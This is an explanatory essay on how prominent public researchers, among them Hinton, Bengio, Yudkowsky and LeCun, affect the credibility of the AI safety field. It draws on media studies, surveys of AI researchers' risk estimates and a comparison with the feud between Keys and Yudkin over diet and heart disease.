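# Public-facing researchers and the credibility of the AI safety field

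## What is a visible scientist, and what makes a field credible?

A visible scientist is a researcher who appears often in the media and is known outside the discipline. The term dates from the 1970s, when Rae Goodell, then a doctoral student in communications at Stanford University, applied it to a small set of American scientists who were often in the news. Visible scientists matter because most people, and many policymakers, know a field through the few members who write popular books, give interviews and testify at hearings, and have little else to judge it by.

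AI safety researchers try to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over it. A few of them have become well known. Does their prominence make the field more or less credible, and to whom? There is some direct evidence about AI, and a longer record from climate science, nutrition and genetics, whose public figures faced similar trouble earlier.

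### Goodell's study and Fahy's

Goodell found her cases by asking a panel of 24 people, most of them science writers, which scientists were the most visible. Their answers, collected in August 1972, gave her 39 names. Barry Commoner, a biologist who campaigned against pollution, got 19 mentions. Paul Ehrlich, a biologist who warned of overpopulation, got 14, and the anthropologist Margaret Mead and the chemist Linus Pauling got ten each. The project took about five years and 95 interviews, according to *Standing in the limelight* (1975) in *Physics Today*. In the book that followed, *The Visible Scientists*, Goodell concentrated on seven people. Nichols's review of the book, *The public perception of science* (1977), lists them as the four above plus the psychologist B. F. Skinner, the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist William Shockley, by then notorious for his claims about race and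 intelligence.

She found that the visible scientist is "relevant, controversial, articulate, colorful, and reputable as a scientist", in the wording that Rödder, Guenther and Joubert quote in *They never appear on TV* (2025). Relevant scientists work on something the public already worries about. Reputable scientists do research that other scientists respect, and most of her subjects had secure careers before they entered public life. Of the five traits, only reputation has much to do with the quality of the science. Being controversial, articulate and colorful is what a journalist on a deadline wants from a source.

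The scientists Goodell studied had also changed how scientists try to influence policy. In the 1950s scientists mostly advised officials in private. By the late 1960s many thought that system was secretive and ineffective, and they turned to the press, lobbying, political campaigns and the courts. They talked about policy more than about their own research, "speaking from personal conscience, not group consensus", as she put it. Goodell worried that a handful of people could dominate the news and distort the issues. To counter this, she proposed that more scientists speak up, and that each say whether they were speaking as an authority or as a concerned citizen.

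Goodell picked people who had already become famous, so we can't tell from her work how many other scientists with the traits she describes (colourful, articulate, controversial) sought the same attention and never got it. This is a selection effect, a distortion that arises because the people studied are not a random sample of the group.

The work of Declan Fahy, a media scholar who took up the subject a generation later, has the same limit. For his book *The New Celebrity Scientists*, he deliberately looked for the most prominent people he could find, according to The Eagle's *SOC professor merges celebrity and science in new book* (2015). He settled on eight, including the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the psychologist Steven Pinker, then read everything they had published and watched all their broadcasts. But while Goodell asked how scientists get into the news and what they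 do there, Fahy asks what happens when publishers and broadcasters turn a scientist into a celebrity. *The Celebrity Scientists* (Fahy, 2010), a thesis on Stephen Hawking, Richard Dawkins, Susan Greenfield and James Lovelock, finds three features of celebrity that a visible scientist need not have: the coverage merges their private and public lives, the culture industry markets their image, and each comes to embody abstract ideas of truth and reason.

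Even visible scientists are not widely known by name. In February 2023, after a pandemic that had made some virologists famous, Rödder, Guenther and Joubert surveyed 1,000 people each in Germany and South Africa and asked them to name up to three visible scientists living in their country. Most named nobody. In the lecture *The Visible Scientist*, the science journalism scholar Dunwoody (2014) put the share of Americans who cannot name a living scientist at almost two-thirds. These findings complicate the idea that the public judges a field by its famous members. Many people may remember that an AI pioneer issued a warning but forget which one, and others will have missed it altogether. The idea is more plausible for journalists, officials and other scientists, who are more likely to know the names.

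### Competence, honesty and goodwill

Credibility is how far an audience judges a speaker or a field to be competent, honest and well-intentioned. The division goes back to Aristotle, who thought a persuasive speaker needed practical intelligence, a virtuous character and good will. Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme (2015), in *Measuring Laypeople's Trust in Experts in a Digital Age*, found a similar division when they had 237 people read a blog post in which a scientist described his own test of a drug meant to sharpen thinking. The readers rated him on pairs of opposites such as competent–incompetent and honest–dishonest, and their ratings fell into three clusters: expertise, integrity and benevolence. Integrity and benevolence were fairly closely correlated (0.63). Expertise and benevolence were only loosely correlated (0.37, or 0.16 after controlling for integrity), which suggests that a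 reader can easily think a scientist very able and still doubt his motives.

Many people seem more confident that scientists are competent than that they are honest or well-meaning. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 71,922 people and found that 78% thought scientists qualified to do high-impact research, while 57% thought most scientists honest and 56% thought most cared about people's well-being. On honesty, 31% chose the middle of the scale and 11% called scientists dishonest. If a public figure can shift opinion of a field, it seems more likely to happen on honesty and goodwill, because so many people are undecided about them. AI researchers may start with less trust, since the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that Americans viewed AI scientists more negatively than scientists in general.

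All of this concerns how people rate a person or a profession, and a field is something in between. Rödder and colleagues distinguish trust in individual scientists, in scientific organisations, and in science as a whole, and they place opinions of visible scientists at the individual level. Those opinions may or may not extend to the scientist's colleagues. When one person's conduct changes the reputation of colleagues or a whole field, the effect is usually called spillover. People who claim that a public figure has helped or hurt AI safety almost always assume that spillover is large.

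### Three audiences

Other scientists, the public and policymakers judge a visible scientist by different things. Scientists look at published results and at whether a colleague respects the usual channels. In 1960, according to *Physics Today*, the journal *Physical Review Letters* warned physicists that it would reject any paper whose main findings had already appeared in newspapers. The public mostly sees the scientist's manner and message. Policymakers need advice they can act on, and they must also consider voters.

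These audiences received Carl Sagan's television series *Cosmos* very differently. Half a billion people in sixty nations watched it, and the accompanying book spent more than 70 weeks on the *New York Times* best-seller list. Students who saw it wanted to become scientists. It also gave Sagan a platform to campaign against nuclear weapons and warn political leaders about nuclear winter, as Fahy recounts in *Carl Sagan, and the Rise of the 'Celebrity Scientist'* (2015), though Fahy does not show that the leaders changed course. Many scientists were unimpressed. Soon after the broadcast, Dunwoody sat on a jury for a science-writing award, and the scientists on the jury refused even to watch the episodes the producers had submitted. The National Academy of Sciences turned Sagan down for membership.

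People now call this the Sagan effect: researchers assume that the more famous a colleague is, the worse their research must be. The usual account of Sagan's case is a little too simple. It includes Harvard's refusal to give him tenure, but Scientific American's *Scientists Should Speak Out More* dates that to the 1960s, so *Cosmos*, which came out in 1980, cannot have caused it, though his earlier publicity may have played a part. In 1994, the Academy that had rejected him gave him its highest honour, the Public Welfare Medal, as Sankaran reported in *NAS Honors Sagan And 14 Other Science Achievers*. The medal recognises extraordinary use of science for the public good, so scientists apparently judged his research and his public service separately.

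Success with the public can also cause trouble with policymakers. Nichols complained in 1977 that congressional committees staged hearings with visible scientists that drew headlines but settled nothing. The witnesses often spoke too far outside their expertise, and Nichols thought this confused the public and discredited science.

### Being believed and deserving belief

Sagan published about 500 papers, roughly one a month over his career, so the peers who dismissed him as a mere populariser were wrong. He was not an isolated case. *Overcoming the Barriers to Greater Public Engagement* cites a study in which academics who did public outreach had a higher bibliographic index, a measure of research output, than colleagues who did none. This does not prove that outreach improves research, since successful researchers probably get more invitations to speak, but it is evidence against the belief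 that popularisers are weak scientists.

Mehmet Oz, a surgeon and talk-show host, is the reverse case, since a vast audience took his advice but other doctors thought it should not. *Science, Celebrities, and Public Engagement* (Caulfield and Fahy, 2016) reports that in April 2015 the news site Vox called him "arguably the most influential health professional in America", and that a group of doctors told Columbia University's dean of medicine they were dismayed that he was still on the faculty. They accused him of pushing unproven health advice for personal gain.

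Credibility, then, is a judgment an audience makes. Hendriks and colleagues invented a scientist, his institute and his drug, and the people asked to rate him still formed a coherent picture of his honesty. Readers who cannot check a claim themselves decide whom to believe instead. This is sensible, but it can lead them to trust someone who is wrong or distrust someone who is right. Distrust is also sometimes justified, and Cologna and colleagues give the example of science's history of unethical experiments on non-white people. A rise or fall in public trust in AI safety researchers would therefore not be evidence of whether their forecasts are correct.

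### The AI safety field and its public voices

Researchers do not agree on what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the label should cover any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI, including work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation. They concede that many people in the field use the term more narrowly, for catastrophic risks from future systems. Most public argument about the field's reputation concerns this narrower sense, which centres on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

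The field in this sense began outside mainstream computer science. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer and researcher, co-founded a small non-profit that is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Much of the early discussion took place on online forums, especially LessWrong, which Yudkowsky started in 2009. Money and recruits came largely from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Some of its members concluded that AI was among the most important problems to work on.

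Universities and companies came in later. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues, then mostly at Google and OpenAI, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit with setting the field's early technical agenda. That year Stuart Russell also opened a centre for the subject at Berkeley. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all set up safety teams, so a good part of the field's researchers now work for the companies whose products they worry about. The field is still small, with about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, according to an estimate by the researcher Stephen McAleese.

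Its public voices come from quite different places:

- Eminent AI scientists: Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook.
- Long-standing advocates: Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.
- Company heads: Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, who warns about a technology that his company sells.
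- Former employees: Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and went on to lead the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*.

The best known of several prominent sceptics is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years and shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He thinks their fears of extinction are misplaced. Because there are eminent scientists on both sides, an outsider cannot decide whom to believe by eminence alone.

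A young field like AI safety probably depends more on its public figures than an old one does. Thirteen of the 39 scientists on Goodell's list worked in physics or something close to it. A reader who disliked Edward Teller, the best-known advocate of the hydrogen bomb, could listen to a dozen others, and had also seen that reactors and transistors work. AI safety has few publicly known members and few settled results. Its most important claims are about systems that nobody has built yet, so outsiders have no long record of success to weigh against one bad interview. The field's uncertain boundary makes this worse. If even the researchers disagree about who belongs to it, a newspaper reader can hardly avoid holding a chief executive's remarks against an academic who has never worked with him.

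This is an inference from how people judge subjects they know little about. It also gives the field some reason for hope, because people with no settled view of AI safety can form a good first impression as easily as a bad one.

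## Who becomes a public voice, and how typical of the field are they?

To become a public voice for AI safety, a researcher has to be willing to speak, get a call from a journalist, and have the result passed on by readers or an algorithm. Other journalists then tend to call the same person. Any of these steps can favour people with unusual views, so what an audience hears may be quite different from what most researchers think.

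### From the laboratory to the news

Few scientists speak to journalists regularly. Rödder and colleagues cite a review of five surveys of German scientists, with over 1,700 respondents in all, which found that contact with the media was common but not routine. Time is one obstacle. Lone Simonsen, an epidemiologist who became Denmark's best-known voice on Covid-19, reported spending 20 hours a week on media work. In AI, willingness probably also depends on opinion. Researchers who are mildly unconcerned have almost no reason to give up the time, while those who think the technology could kill everyone have a strong one, as do sceptics who think the fear itself does harm.

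Journalists then choose among the scientists who are willing to speak publicly. A team of science communication researchers studied who became prominent in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. For each of 16 countries, they picked the scientist they judged most visible, based on media diaries, local knowledge and sometimes searches of news mentions. They then checked the 16 against twelve traits that earlier writers had found in famous scientists. The average age was 59, 13 were men, and ten already held high-profile posts. All had appeared in the media before the pandemic, six of them often, which fits the idea that coverage leads to more coverage. Almost all became involved in some public controversy, though most kept to their own subject.

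All 16 people in the sample matched at least eight of the twelve traits, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the sample, like Goodell's, includes only people who became famous. Fame also doesn't always follow scientific standing. Rödder and colleagues mention an Italian study in which visibility during the pandemic was associated with a low scientific reputation.

Rödder and colleagues asked people in Germany and South Africa to name a living scientist working in their country. Of the 1,000 Germans, 380 could, and 174 of those named Christian Drosten, a virologist with a popular podcast. In South Africa, 321 people could, and their most frequent answer was Wouter Basson, a cardiologist who had run the apartheid government's secret chemical and biological weapons project. Some people named non-scientists, including 82 Germans who gave the health minister and 14 South Africans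 who gave Elon Musk. Rödder and colleagues suggest that the public readily assumes that anyone who talks about science is a scientist. If that is right, many people will count the head of an AI company as an AI researcher.

The same respondents rated ten statements about visible scientists, first as they are and then as they should be. They most wanted visible scientists to have a good scientific reputation. Those who thought visible scientists had a good reputation also tended to trust scientists more (a correlation of 0.50 in Germany and 0.46 in South Africa), though this doesn't establish which opinion came first. Trust was almost unrelated to whether people thought visible scientists strayed outside their expertise. A few respondents distrusted visibility itself, including one who wrote that "real scientists do not appear in public!"

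### Outlets, platforms and money

Online platforms allow people to become public voices without being called by a journalist. The youngest of the 16 pandemic scientists, the Brazilian biologist Atila Iamarino, had become known through YouTube and had 1.2 million Twitter followers by September 2021.

The best measurement of how outlets differ comes from climate science. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists and contrarians* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared how often 386 contrarians, people who publicly dispute mainstream climate science, and 386 highly cited climate scientists appeared in about 100,000 English-language media articles. The contrarians appeared in 49% more articles than the scientists. In mainstream outlets alone the gap was only 1%, so most of the excess came from newer and smaller outlets. The contrarians had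 published far less scientific research, so even near-equal coverage overstated their scientific standing.

The comparison is not quite fair to journalists. Petersen and colleagues drew the contrarians partly from lists of people known for public campaigning, and chose the scientists for their citations. Many of the scientists may never have wanted to be in the news. Counting names also gives the same weight to an article that attacks a contrarian as to one that relies on him. The method would be hard to repeat for AI, because climate scientists had a consensus to measure the contrarians against, while AI researchers have no consensus on extinction risk.

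Studies of AI news have found a different imbalance, towards companies. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, analysed eight months of coverage in six British news outlets. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice the share from universities, and 12% of the articles mentioned Musk. That was four years before ChatGPT, and the mix has probably changed since. But researchers still complain of an imbalance. A University College London team that surveyed AI researchers said that their wide range of views was "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", according to Tech Brew (2025). The team meant company heads, technology evangelists and self-proclaimed experts.

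Funding also affects who gets heard. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, runs the Digital Media Accelerator, which funds online creators to make content about AI and its risks. Parts of the industry pay for the opposite message on a larger scale. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes much state-level regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its advocacy arm, Build American AI, then announced a $10 million advertising campaign. Funders can influence what audiences see without changing anyone's mind, because they can choose creators who already agree with them. The number of worried or cheerful videos in a person's feed is therefore poor evidence of what researchers think.

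### How far selection can distort the picture

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, each with an estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Most say 10% or less. Thirty sceptics say zero, and thirty alarmed researchers say 90%. Journalists print 100 quotations. In the "even" case, they try to be balanced and give 40 to the sceptics, 40 to the alarmed and 20 to everyone else. In the "tilted" case, they give 20 to the sceptics, 60 to the alarmed and 20 to everyone else.

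| Estimate | Researchers | Quotations, even | Quotations, tilted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 | 40 | 20 |
| 1% | 270 | 6 | 6 |
| 5% | 300 | 6 | 6 |
| 10% | 250 | 5 | 5 |
| 30% | 120 | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 30 | 40 | 60 |
| **Median** | **5%** | **5%** | **90%** |
| **Mean** | **10.6%** | **37.8%** | **55.8%** |

When journalists quote both extremes equally, the median quoted estimate stays at 5%, the true figure, but hardly any reader would guess it. The quoted estimates average 38%, and the field seems to consist of two hostile camps, because four in five quotations come from the 6% of researchers at the extremes. The distortion is worse in the tilted case, where moving a fifth of the quotations raises the median from 5% to 90%, although no researcher has changed their mind. Quoting both extremes equally therefore doesn't protect an audience from a false picture, and small changes in whom journalists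 call can alter that picture greatly.

### What AI researchers say when someone asks them

Checking whether anything like this has happened in AI requires the opinions of researchers who did not volunteer them. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has been trying to collect such opinions the longest, by surveying people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. It ran its latest survey in 2024 and released the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The blogger Scott Alexander reports in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that over half of those researchers gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and that 72% wanted AI safety research to have more priority.

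Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was worded. "Over half" in 2024 could therefore be a substantial rise in concern or only a slight one.

The wording of a survey question can affect estimates of AI risk in odd ways. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly assigned its respondents one of three versions of a question. One version asked about extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances of any kind, and the median answer was 5%. Another asked about the same outcome only if it happened because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so at least one of these medians is a poor guide to what researchers believe. No individual contradicted themselves,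 since each saw only one version. AI Impacts acknowledges in its methods *FAQ* that experts' predictions are often inconsistent across framings. It also cites an experiment by other researchers in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and being asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own results, because someone who means a tiny fraction of a percent would more naturally write 0% or 1% than 5%.

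The question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, and some respondents said in written comments that they had outcomes other than extinction in mind. A headline that half of AI researchers see a one-in-ten chance of human extinction therefore overstates the survey's result.

The other standing objection, raised by a reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), is that researchers who don't worry about AI may never have opened the survey. AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers in 2023, and 15% took part. AI Impacts has a fairly good answer. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and respondents got $50. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few people quit when extinction came up. The most useful evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines had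 the same median estimate, 5%, as everyone else.

That last check rules out the idea that people very worried about extinction produced the result by responding in disproportionate numbers. It is less useful for detecting the opposite bias. Researchers who have thought hard about extinction, decided it is nonsense and refuse to fill in surveys about it would be missing from the sample, and they wouldn't belong with the people who had thought little about it either. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people a way to say why they were declining. Only twelve did, too few to settle the matter. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they didn't want to encourage the consequences they expected from such research.

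Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complained more broadly that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. The UCL team avoided this problem by asking more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that most did not name the existential threat as their greatest worry. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of the people invited to the UCL survey responded.

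The two surveys conflict less than their headlines do. A researcher can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Experts who rate many risks side by side also spread their concern widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The five harms they rated most severe for the next five years included dangerous AI capabilities, false information and the centralisation of power. Even with practical countermeasures, they gave five risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, and two of those were environmental harm and inequality with unemployment. The best-known AI safety figures are not famous for either subject.

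### The famous and the typical

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the risk estimates of eleven public figures. The highest are from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (99.9%), Yudkowsky (more than 95%) and Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks (more than 80%). Bengio's estimate is 20%, Hinton's is 10–20% and Amodei's is 10–25%. LeCun's is the lowest, at less than 0.01%.

If each range counts as its midpoint, the median of the eleven estimates is 20%, four times the usual median in the 2023 survey. The gap at the lower end is more striking. Ten of the eleven give 10% or more, while roughly half to three-fifths of researchers in 2023 gave less than that. LeCun is the only one of the eleven below 10%, and he represents those researchers poorly, since half of all respondents said 5% or more. Many researchers think the risk is about 3% and would like more safety research, but no famous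 person represents that view.

This list is not a random sample of public voices either. It draws partly on PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI, and it includes people who are not AI researchers, such as Musk and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The figures also change when others repeat them. Alexander, for example, quotes Hinton at 10–50%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* itself warns that "doom" can mean extinction, disempowerment or some other existential catastrophe.

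The conditions attached to an estimate are easy to lose in the same way. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates that surfaced in September 2026. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, gave more than a 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% and named no period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. These are answers to three different questions, but a news story that lists them together makes them look like a ranking of how frightened each man is.

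The public voices are more worried than AI researchers in general, but they may be fairly typical of people who work on AI safety or follow it closely. In February 2026, 59 people at an effective altruism community event put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at a median of 25%, close to the median of the eleven. Before the speakers began at a Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey was about 50%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who attend an event about AI catastrophe are not a representative sample, and a speaker who mostly meets such audiences could easily overestimate how many researchers agree.

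Public voices and the wider field seem closer on what to do about the risk. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Because they chose to sign, they can't represent colleagues who did not, but their number shows that support extends well beyond a few celebrities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Yudkowsky's wish to halt that work therefore has much more support among researchers than his 95% estimate does.

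## What do endorsements and disputes among eminent scientists do to a field's standing?

For years, people could easily dismiss the AI safety field by pointing out that few leading machine learning researchers endorsed it. In 2023 two of the most eminent did, and a third of equal rank said publicly that the other two were wrong. Explaining why these statements should have affected the field's standing is much easier than showing that they did.

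### Hinton and Bengio go public

On 1 May 2023 the *New York Times* reported that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the paper that part of him regretted his life's work. He had once thought that machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did.

Hinton's alarm came partly from his own research. According to a commenter on the forum essay *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers*, he had been looking for a learning method that a brain could plausibly use, and he decided that backpropagation, the method behind modern neural networks, would beat anything modelled on biology. Hinton also argued that many identical copies of a digital system can each learn from different data and then share what they learned, which people can't do.

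Yoshua Bengio changed his mind at about the same time. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked laboratories to pause training the most powerful systems for at least six months. Hinton didn't sign it. By August Bengio was writing that human-level AI would probably arrive within 5 to 20 years, though he had earlier thought it would take at least 20.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* appeared on 30 May. Its signatories declare in a single sentence that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio head the list, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic come soon after. Other signatories include Stuart Russell, senior AI scientists in Beijing, the philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers, a former prime minister of Nepal and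 the musician Grimes. Yann LeCun did not sign, but a research scientist at Meta, then his employer, did.

The sentence is easy to sign because it gives no probability, date, policy or account of how extinction would happen. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 90% could both agree with it. The signatures therefore show that many eminent people think the danger deserves attention, but not that they agree on how large it is.

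The Center for AI Safety also wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts were worried. Common knowledge is something that people know, know that others know, and so on. It matters for a field's standing among scientists because a researcher who is privately worried may keep quiet for fear that colleagues will laugh. A long list of respected names makes that fear less reasonable.

In October 2024 Hinton shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield for work that made machine learning with neural networks possible. The prize gave no new reason to think his warnings correct, but far more people have heard of the Nobel Prize than of the Turing Award. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, another signatory, shared the chemistry prize the next day.

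### Did the field's standing rise?

Most of the evidence is anecdotal. *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* mentions a friend who had found the field's arguments unconvincing until Hinton spoke up. Just after the Nobel announcement, another forum user asked *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" means existential risk). Most who replied thought his name helped with the public and with elites. One wrote that Hinton's concern was evidence that the worry "isn't silly", a weaker claim than that the worry is correct. Another thought he legitimised the movement "maybe more than anyone else".

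These people know the field well and talk to outsiders about it, so their impressions are some evidence. But nearly all of them were already sympathetic. Neither Hinton nor LeCun had changed the questioner's own view much.

The available numbers do not show a jump in AI researchers' interest in safety after the warnings. In the AI Impacts surveys, the share who wanted AI safety research prioritized more rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022, before the warnings, and then only to 72% in 2024. The yearly number of AI safety papers also grew before the warnings, roughly quadrupling between 2017 and 2022, according to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory.

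Later growth is hard to attribute to any one person, because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would have drawn money and researchers to the subject anyway. Funding is even harder to interpret, because one of the field's largest donors, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed that same month.

None of these figures directly measures the field's standing. A researcher could become less contemptuous of people who work on the risk without changing their own estimate of it. Measuring such a shift would require surveys of what AI researchers thought of the AI safety field before and after May 2023, and nobody seems to have done them.

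### Why agreement persuades

The best evidence on how expert agreement affects people's views comes from climate science. In *Learning from and about scientists*, Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,545 Americans. The 847 in the control group imagined that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed that humans were changing the climate. For each level, they rated their own belief from 0 to 100, as well as the scientists' skill and bias.

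Each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by 0.24 points on average, so moving from an even split to 97% agreement would add about 11 points. Some of this rise seems to come from a better opinion of the scientists. People reason that scientists are unlikely to agree so widely unless they know what they are doing, and then give more weight to the scientists' claims.

Orchinik and colleagues attribute up to about 40% of the total effect to the scientists' perceived credibility, mainly their skill. Their detailed estimates varied widely, from 45% in the main sample and 40% in a second sample of 521 people to only 9% in a third of 1,446. These estimates depend on a statistical model because researchers can't randomly assign people an opinion of scientists' skill. The researchers did randomly assign some people to read a paragraph on the long history of climate science. Reading it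 raised belief in human-caused climate change by about 2.4 points, which supports the idea that a field's reputation affects whether people accept its conclusions.

Agreement also made the scientists look more biased. Scientists in a field can agree because they are competent or because they are colluding, and participants considered both explanations. When imagined agreement rose from 97% to 99%, belief fell for 54% of participants, though some of those drops are probably noise in how people use a 100-point scale.

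The AI safety field can't use this kind of message about extinction. "97% of climate scientists" is a share of a known group, but a list of signatures doesn't show whether the signers are most of the profession or a small part of it. Orchinik and colleagues also never asked about agreement below 50%, so their results don't show what happens when a view goes from almost no expert support to a good deal of it, which is closer to what happened to AI safety in 2023.

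### Five endorsements or one?

A list of eminent names should do more to change a reasonable person's mind if the people on it reached their views separately.

A reader who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI poses a serious risk of extinction puts the odds at 1 to 19. If an eminent scientist is twice as likely to give a warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, one warning should double those odds to 2 to 19, or just under 10%. Five independent warnings should double them five times, to 32 to 19, or about 63%.

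Now suppose that all five scientists were convinced by the same argument and had no other reason for concern. The reader has then learned of only one argument, so the five warnings together may do no more than double the odds. The reader's estimate should stay just under 10%, even though the list looks the same.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. When several experts separately check an argument and endorse it, it is less likely to contain a mistake. But their endorsements can't make it stronger evidence than it would be for someone who already knew it was sound. If a sound version would triple the odds, a reader who starts at 1 to 19, or 5%, can't get past 3 to 19, or about 14%, however many experts endorse it.

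Hinton's and Bengio's warnings were not fully independent. The two had known each other's work for decades, and both shortened their forecasts after the rapid improvement of language models surprised them. Hinton's comparison between digital and biological learning is a separate argument, so his warning adds some evidence to Bengio's. People who signed the 2023 statement because Hinton had signed it add much less. The multiplier for the whole list is probably well above two, but far below what it would be if each name counted as independent evidence.

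The same calculation should include dissent. If LeCun's disagreement is half as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't, it cancels one of the doublings. An advocate who quotes Hinton but not LeCun is therefore citing evidence selectively.

### Does building AI make someone an expert on its dangers?

*The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* takes seriously the common objection that designing neural networks and predicting their effect on the world are different skills. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun deserve credit for backing neural networks when most of their colleagues preferred programs built from explicit symbols and rules, and for continuing through the lean years around 2000. But the essay suggests that they were right partly for the wrong reason, since they were attracted by a resemblance to the brain that probably does not explain why the networks work so well. They also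 failed to foresee how quickly AI would improve in the years just before they spoke out. Hinton also made a well-known failed forecast about radiologists.

Nobody has a much better claim to expertise on AI risk than AI specialists. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. The AI specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. But both groups underestimated AI progress in mathematics, and the superforecasters did so by more. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, the AI specialists gave 8.6%, and AI did it in July 2025. General forecasting skill was not a better guide to AI than knowledge of AI, so the superforecasters'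 lower extinction estimate may not mean that the specialists are too alarmed.

The essay concludes that the three pioneers' opinions should count for more than most people's, but that any single expert's opinion should count for less on AI risk than on most subjects. It also concludes that the friend whom Hinton swayed changed his mind too much. This seems about right. Hinton's support is good evidence against the claim that only people who don't understand AI worry about it, but weak evidence for any particular probability.

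### When eminent scientists disagree: the case of nutrition

Eminent researchers in nutrition science also quarrelled in public. Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, argued that saturated fat raised cholesterol and so caused heart disease. He organised a study of diet and heart disease in seven countries, and *Time* put him on its cover in 1961. In London, John Yudkin blamed sugar, most famously in his 1972 book *Pure, White and Deadly*.

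Yudkin pointed out that heart disease was more common in countries where people ate more sugar, and reported that heart patients had eaten more of it than other people. Keys answered that people in those countries also ate more saturated fat, and that the link with sugar disappeared once he allowed for this. Other researchers failed to reproduce Yudkin's findings in patients. Keys also called Yudkin's case a "mountain of nonsense" and accused him of producing propaganda for the meat and dairy industries.

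Keys won the dispute, and Yudkin's reputation suffered for decades. In 2016, researchers in San Francisco published documents showing that the sugar industry had paid Harvard scientists in the 1960s for a review that played down sugar's role. Some historians replied that industry funding was routine at the time and that scientists on both sides took it. The World Health Organization now advises people to get less than 10% of their energy from saturated fat and less than 10% from added and similar sugars, so the two men's warnings were more compatible than they seemed during the feud.

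Nobody measured what that feud did to public confidence, but later researchers have studied the effects of contradictory nutrition advice. In 2014 the communication scholar Rebekah Nagler analysed a survey of 631 American adults. Those who had seen more conflicting news about foods such as wine, fish and coffee were more confused about nutrition. Confused people tended to think worse of nutrition advice as a whole, and those who thought worse of it were less inclined to exercise or to eat fruit and vegetables, even though hardly any expert disputes that these habits are healthy.

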